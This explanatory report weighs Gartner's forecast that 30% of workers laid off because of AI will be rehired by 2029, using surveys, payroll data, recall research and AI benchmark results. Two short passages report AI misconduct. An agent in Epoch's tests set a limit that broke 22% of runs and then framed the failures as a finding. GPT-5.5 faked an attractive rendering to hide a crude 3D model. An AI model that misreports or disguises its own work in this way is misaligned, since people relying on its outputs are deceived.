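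Careless answers could explain part of the excess. If one American respondent in ten chose yes or no at random, there would be about 51 false reports. Reaching 197 would require nearly four in ten to answer at random, so many people probably also understood the question more broadly than SHL intended. An accounts clerk whose employer gave invoice checking to an AI tool for a month, then handed the task back to the clerk, might well say that AI had replaced them and that the employer had asked them to return, even though they were never laid off.

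The sample also leaves out people without a job, including those who lost one to AI and are still unemployed. People who returned to their old employer could take part, so any rehiring rate calculated from this sample would be too high, even if every answer was accurate.

SHL also asked what would persuade people to return. The most common condition was a substantial pay rise (51%), followed by guarantees of job security (42%) and openness about how the employer would use AI in the role (40%). About 30% of the Americans wanted an apology or acknowledgement from the company's leaders. Only 8% would not return under any circumstances, which SmarterArticles calculates is about two dozen people. SHL's Lucy Beaumont told Bussewitz that many people don't want to return to a company that laid them off, which could be consistent with the 8% figure because people often accept jobs they don't want.

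These conditions are weak evidence that rehiring will be expensive. They show what people would like, and if many respondents had never lost a job to AI, they were imagining the situation. SHL counted people whose employers had asked them back, but did not establish how many accepted or on what terms.

### Company records of people who returned

Visier, which sells software for analysing workforce data, examined records of 2.4 million employees at 142 large organisations around the world. Its *Layoff Boomerangs* reports that about 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the company that had let them go. As Visier points out, this figure comes from employment records, so it doesn't depend on what managers remember or want to admit. Visier also has figures on what returning employees earn.

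The figure first appeared in 2025, and Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back* states that the data run from 2018 to 2024 and count people rehired within 15 months. Challenger began tracking AI as a reason for layoffs only in 2023, and its counts stayed small until 2025, so AI cannot have played much part in most of these layoffs. Visier's published results do not separate layoffs by cause.

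Visier's researcher Andrea Derler told Axios that the rehiring rate had been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent uptick whose cause was hard to identify. Companies were therefore rehiring a small share of the people they laid off long before they could have attributed those layoffs to AI. Many readers will have got a different impression, because Axios' headline, *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), attributes the trend to AI, and Jacobs does the same in *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* for TechSpot.

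The 15-month limit makes the rate somewhat too low for a comparison with Gartner's forecast, which allows until 2029. But returning employees came back after just under six months on average, and most within 10 months, so a longer window would probably add only a modest number. Even double the rate would be under 11%.

This timing counts against Gartner's forecast. If AI layoffs follow the same pattern, most people who lost their jobs in 2025 and had not returned by the end of 2026 will never return. Gartner's Dion Love suggests that employers may take longer to notice what they have lost when software is doing part of the work. By then, however, more of their former staff will have settled into other jobs.

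Visier also found that high performers were more than twice as likely to return as other employees, and that managers were 68% more likely to return than people who managed nobody. Employees with 10 to 15 years at the company returned at a rate 42% higher than other groups. This is good evidence that employers miss experience, as Gartner argues. But in the Careerminds survey, the largest share of respondents (31.5%) named entry-level roles as the ones AI layoffs had affected most. If AI layoffs fall mainly on junior staff, employers may want to rehire a smaller share of them than after an ordinary layoff.

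Returning employees received a pay rise of 5%, compared with 2% for colleagues who had stayed. This supports Gartner's claim that rehiring costs more, though "significantly" looks exaggerated for pay. The 5% rise is also well below the substantial rise that half of SHL's respondents wanted.

Visier makes the cost sound larger by adding it up for a whole industry. It supposes that finance companies laid off 83,000 people in 2024 and rehired 7.5% of them on $100,000 salaries plus a 3% premium. The premiums total about $19 million a year, which Visier's title calls a mistake. That is only $3,000 a year for each returning employee, while the 83,000 salaries would have cost $8.3 billion a year. The total excludes severance, recruitment and lost productivity, which probably matter far more than the pay rise.

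### What research on recalls adds

Economists have studied the same question for much longer, calling it recall. The best-known recent work, *Recall and Unemployment* by Shigeru Fujita and Giuseppe Moscarini (2017), used a US government survey that follows the same households over time. It found that more than 40% of workers who went from a job into unemployment later returned to the same employer.

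Gartner's 30% should be compared with rehiring after permanent layoffs, although it looks low beside this result. Most of the workers who returned had been on temporary layoff, which means that their employer had told them to expect to come back. Typically, a car factory sends its workers home for two months while it installs new equipment. An employer that replaces a claims handler with software isn't planning to call the handler back.

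Fujita and Moscarini found that over a fifth of those who returned had lost their jobs permanently and had not expected to go back. This implies that a rough minimum of 12% of workers who lost their jobs permanently returned. Out of 100 workers who became unemployed, about 40 returned, 32 from temporary layoff and eight from permanent job loss. At most 68 of the 100 had therefore lost their jobs permanently, and eight out of 68 is about 12%. The true rate is higher if some workers on temporary layoff never went back.

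Differences in the data can explain why this is more than twice Visier's 5.3%. Fujita and Moscarini studied people who became unemployed, which leaves out those who went straight to another job and so had less reason to return. Their data also include small firms and seasonal trades such as construction, where employers often take back people they know. AI-attributed layoffs are mostly in office work and at larger companies, so Visier's figure is the better guide.

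For Gartner's forecast to come true, employers would have to rehire people laid off because of AI at about two and a half times the ordinary minimum rate or nearly six times the rate at large companies, depending on which figure is the better guide. That could happen if a large share of the cuts were premature. But employers make plenty of mistakes in ordinary layoffs too, and they usually respond by hiring someone else, spreading the work among the remaining staff or doing without.

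### Which figures are comparable with Gartner's 30%

None of these figures measures exactly what Gartner forecast, the share of people laid off because of AI who return to the same employer. Visier's comes closest because it measures the share of laid-off workers who return to the same employer, but it covers layoffs of all kinds. Fujita and Moscarini's estimate is useful for the same reason and has the same weakness. Careerminds' figures are comparable only if "rehired" means refilling a role with anyone. Robert Half and Orgvue counted employers, so their results are closer to Gartner's February forecast that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. They are only a rough check on that forecast because neither is limited to customer service.

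| Source | What the figure is a share of | Result | Comparable with Gartner's 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, United States | Employers that cut positions after adopting AI | 32% restored the same or similar ones (29% in June coverage) | No, it counts employers |
| Robert Half, Canada | Employers that cut jobs during early AI adoption | 34% restored the same or similar ones | No, it counts employers |
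| Orgvue | Organisations that cut jobs expecting AI savings | 32% rehired staff | No, it counts organisations |
| Careerminds | Companies with AI-led layoffs | 32.7% refilled 25% to 50% of the roles, and 35.6% more than half | Only if refilling a role counts as rehiring |
| SHL | All employed adults surveyed | 19% in the US and 13% in the UK said AI replaced them and the employer asked them back | No, the base is all workers, and the US figure is implausibly high |
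| Visier | Employees laid off for any reason | 5.3% returned to the same employer | Yes, as a base rate for large companies |
| Fujita and Moscarini | Workers who became unemployed after losing a job permanently | At least 12% returned to the same employer | Yes, as a base rate, but it leaves out people who went straight to another job |

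## AI progress to 2029 and how to check the forecast

Employers that have already refilled jobs did so because AI could not do some of the work in 2025 or early 2026. Gartner's forecast runs to 2029, so it also depends on how many of those weaknesses last and whether employers hire people before better software arrives. Gartner does not discuss this in either release. These questions became more pressing within two months of the September forecast, when the best score on a leading test of paid freelance work more than doubled.

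### How much paid work AI agents complete unaided

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure how often AI agents can finish real freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, including floor plans, 3D models, animated adverts and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

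The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when Diamond, Yue and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That was still the top score on 7 September (Yanakiev, 2026), two days before Gartner's release. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 later raised it to 21.25%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 41.3%.

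The top score therefore doubled about every three months for a year. That pace can't last, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%, but even with much slower progress, AI would be able to complete all but a few of these projects by 2029.

Part of the rise came from giving agents more resources. The testers raised the spending limit on computing from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. They also added a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it improves. The later scores are still fair, since an employer could do the same.

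The increase in the success rate from 15.8% to 41.3% could determine whether using an agent saves money. Suppose a client tries the agent first on every project, at $150 a time, and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. The average project in the index costs about $633. At a 15.8% success rate, the client would spend an average of $683 per project ($150 plus 84.2% of $633), more than hiring a freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it would spend $522 and save about a sixth. This estimate leaves out the cost of checking the agent's work, and assumes that every attempt uses the full $150 and that agents do equally well on cheap and expensive projects.

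A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI could replace 41.3% of workers. The index excludes work with direct client contact, such as customer service, where Klarna and Commonwealth Bank had problems. The projects are also unusually self-contained. A freelancer making a floor plan starts with a written brief and a folder of files, while a claims handler may have to find out which colleague knows about a disputed policy. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on tests like this would not imply that AI could take over whole professions.

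The research group Epoch AI tested agents on work closer to an ordinary job, using tasks its own staff regularly do and the standards it applies to them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models met an average of 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the test runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

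Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard. These results make AI look slightly less useful than it is, because Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first try and that Epoch has partly automated in its daily work. An earlier attempt by Epoch researcher Anson Ho to automate Ho's own job failed on every task, but Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade, around when Gartner's forecast falls due.

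### Two views of the next three years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change than Gartner's argument allows for. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

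An AI that is superhuman at AI research would not necessarily be good at handling insurance claims, so the group's more relevant prediction for most laid-off workers is a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. If it does, and employers can afford it, they will have little reason to rehire anyone for office work in 2029.

The main evidence for these dates is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Several other methods, most of which extend recent trends, gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

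That is a lot to infer from an uncertain estimate for one company, and the group revises its dates quickly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at under 4%. Its earlier forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace the group had predicted for 2025, and later revised that figure to about 75%. Yet in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that automated coding was advancing faster than they had expected. Even if the group is off by a year or two, AI would still be able to do most office work within Gartner's forecast period.

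In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. AI can greatly speed up human researchers before it can do good research without them, so this result conflicts less with METR's estimate than it seems to.

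Some evidence points to an organisational bottleneck even in programming, where AI is especially strong. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough. An employer that had laid off programmers because agents were producing more code might soon want to rehire some of them as reviewers.

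The two groups disagree most about whether advanced AI would remove such bottlenecks. An AI company could have a system capable of all office work in 2027, while an insurer in 2029 still runs its claims on a 20-year-old database that the system cannot use safely. The insurer would also need permission from regulators, a way to correct mistakes and someone to take responsibility for them. If it had dismissed its claims handlers before these were in place, it would need people again, as Gartner expects.

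But slow organisations don't necessarily make Gartner's forecast more likely to come true, because they may also be slow to rehire. The same insurer might take two years to admit that it had cut too many jobs and another year to approve the hiring. Slow adoption would also mean fewer layoffs because of AI, which would change the number of people rehired but not necessarily the percentage.

### How better AI could reduce rehiring

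Better AI could reduce rehiring even before it arrives, if employers expect it soon. Suppose an insurer finds that it laid off 30 too many claims handlers and is losing $300,000 a month through errors and departing customers. Rehiring them would stop those losses but cost $200,000 a month in wages, plus a one-time $1.2 million for recruitment and training. At a net gain of $100,000 a month, the insurer would need a year to recover the one-time cost. It will therefore accept the losses if it expects adequate software in nine months, but rehire the workers if it expects to wait three years, which would leave it $2.4 million better off.

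Executives' expectations therefore matter as much as the actual pace of progress. After a jump like the one in November, many may decide to wait for the next model, and some will be disappointed. Prices also give them a reason to wait. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs less to use than the version before it.

Better AI would also increase the number of workers whom employers lay off and never need to rehire. Suppose employers blame AI for 200,000 layoffs by the end of 2026 and eventually rehire 10% of those workers. By 2029 they lay off another 800,000, using software that does the work well, and rehire only 2% of them. They will have rehired 36,000 of a million people, or 3.6%. Employers could therefore make most of the early mistakes Gartner describes while the overall rate stays far below 30%.

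### How premature layoffs could increase it

Rehiring could still rise while AI improves, if executives' expectations rise faster. For example, two insurers might each have 100 claims handlers. One expects software to do the work of 50 handlers and dismisses 50. The software does the work of only 40, so the insurer refills 10 jobs, or 20% of those it cut. The other insurer has better software but expects it to do the work of 80 handlers, and dismisses 80. The software does the work of only 56, so the insurer refills 24 jobs, or 30% of those it cut.

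Employers could easily make this kind of mistake if they let AI assess its own usefulness. The Remote Labor Index built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human reviewers on older models. The judge then put the automation rate for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model not used in the adjustment, at 17.9%, while human reviewers put it at 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, which was actually crude and misshapen, but a reviewer had to open the 3D file to see that. A company that checked only the pictures would think it needed fewer designers than it did.

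Executives also can't rely on how long a task takes people to predict whether AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that take people longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. An employer that chooses which jobs to cut by how long their tasks take could lay off the wrong people.

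Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes the latest AI as "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one part of most jobs. The remaining weaknesses are also harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. This could make overconfident layoffs more likely, since an employer that sees excellent results in a demonstration may not discover the weaknesses until after it has laid off staff.

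In 2026 and 2027, premature layoffs will probably increase rehiring more than better AI reduces it, because employers are cutting jobs now and agents still fail at most complete projects. By 2029, the improvement in AI seems more likely to have the larger effect. Employers are also more likely to refill a few roles with people who can supervise the new tools than to restore the old department. The progress since September is therefore a reason to lower Gartner's figure, especially if it refers to the same people returning.

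### Gartner's record on jobs

Gartner has been forecasting AI's effect on jobs for over a decade. In October 2014 its head of research, Peter Sondergaard, predicted that software, robots and smart machines would take over one in three jobs by 2025. Nothing like this happened in the United States, where employment grew by 10.9% in the decade to 2025, to 170.3 million jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

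Employment can grow while machines eliminate jobs, so job growth alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong. But if machines had taken over a third of the roughly 154 million American jobs at the start of that decade, or 51 million, the economy would have had to create about 68 million others to reach the 2025 total. Replacement on that scale is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% of freelance projects that the best agent could complete in late 2025, although older software and robots had replaced some workers too. Gartner's more recent estimate is far lower, at about 6 million jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2029, or less than 0.2% of the total.

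The 2014 forecast was therefore wrong by a wide margin, if "take over" means that machines do the work instead of people. Gartner could say that software has changed at least a third of jobs, which is probably true, but almost any forecast about office technology would be correct by that standard.

In December 2017 Gartner predicted that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 and eliminate 1.8 million, for a net gain of 500,000. Nobody can score this forecast fairly, because official statistics don't record which jobs AI created or eliminated. The predicted gain was also less than 0.02% of the world's jobs, and the pandemic put many millions of people out of work in 2020, which would have hidden an effect many times larger.

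Gartner now expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates by 2028 or 2029, about eight years later than its earlier date of 2020. This suggests that Gartner no longer believes it happened in 2020, though it could also think that newer AI has since turned a net gain in jobs into a net loss.

These two forecasts, one wrong and one impossible to check, are too few to estimate how reliable Gartner is, and there seems to be no independent study of how often its job forecasts come true. They show that a precise number and a date are not enough to make a forecast checkable. The AI Futures Project made its record easier to judge by comparing its numerical predictions with what happened and publishing the shortfall. Gartner can do the same in 2027, when its forecast that half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI will rehire comes due.

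### Scoring the 2029 forecast

Scoring the forecast fairly requires agreeing, before the results come in, on what counts as rehiring. Suppose employers lay off 1,000 workers and name AI as the reason. By the deadline, 100 of those workers have returned to their old employers. The employers have also filled 150 of the other roles with new staff and given the work of another 50 to an offshore contractor.

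| What counts as rehiring | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed workers who return to the same employer | 100 | 10% |
| Those workers, plus other roles the employer refills in-house | 250 | 25% |
| All of these, plus roles that go to the offshore contractor | 300 | 30% |

Gartner's wording fits the 10% figure best, because it says the dismissed employees themselves will be rehired. A sympathetic reader might call the forecast nearly right at 25%. It came true exactly only if the count includes the contractor's staff, whom the employer never hired.

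The rate also depends on which workers are counted. Suppose AI took over the work of 600 of the 1,000, while the other 400 lost their jobs to ordinary cost cutting that employers blamed on AI. If 20 of the 600 and 80 of the 400 return, the rate is about 3% for workers whom AI replaced, 20% for the others and 10% overall. Gartner's phrase "due to replacement by AI" suggests using the 3% rate, but an outsider can seldom separate the two groups. A scorer would have to use the reason the employer gave, so the result would include some AI washing.

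Timing is also a problem because someone dismissed just before the deadline has had almost no time to be rehired. A scorer could follow every worker for the same period, such as 24 months, and count only those dismissed by the end of 2027. This would be fairer than a single cut-off date but would exclude later layoffs, made when AI will presumably be better. Reporting the rehiring rate for each year of dismissal would show whether it falls as AI improves.

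Scoring the forecast also requires a margin of error, which Gartner did not give. It would be reasonable to accept anything from 25% to 35%. A random sample of 1,000 laid-off workers would give a result accurate to about three percentage points, enough to tell 10% from 30%. The workers would have to come from many employers, because one company's decision can bring back hundreds of people at once.

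To check the claim about cost, a scorer could compare each returning worker's pay, plus the cost of recruitment and training, with what the employer paid before the layoff. "Often" could mean in more than half of cases, and "significantly" at least 10% more. Other thresholds would be equally defensible if the scorer chose them in advance. The condition in Gartner's October headline would need a separate test for which employers had overhauled their planning.

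### The data that would settle it

Payroll records are the best source for counting workers who return because they identify both the worker and the employer. ADP and Visier already hold such records for millions of people, and Visier has used its own to calculate the 5.3% return rate for layoffs of all kinds. The published figures don't include the reason for each layoff. If Visier's clients recorded which layoffs were because of AI, Visier could calculate a separate return rate for those workers. Payroll records with job titles could also show whether the employer had refilled a role with someone else.

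Official layoff notices could show which layoffs employers attribute to AI. Larger American employers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and New York State added a question about AI and automation to its notice form in 2025. However, these notices don't cover small layoffs, and an employer that fears bad publicity can answer no. They also usually give the number of workers affected but not the information needed to follow each one.

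A state could overcome that last problem by combining two sets of records it already has. It would start with the layoff notices in which employers cited AI, find the workers who left those employers around the date of the layoff, and look for them in the wage records that employers file every quarter for unemployment insurance. A worker who reappeared under the same employer would count as a return, and the state could also see whether their pay had risen. Some workers would have resigned or retired around the same time, so the state would ideally ask employers for a list of those they dismissed.

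Wage records usually lack job titles, so they could show the 10% in the example but not the 25%. The 50 roles that went to the offshore contractor would not appear in American payroll or wage records. Only the employer's contracts would show them, and Forrester expects employers to keep such reversals quiet.
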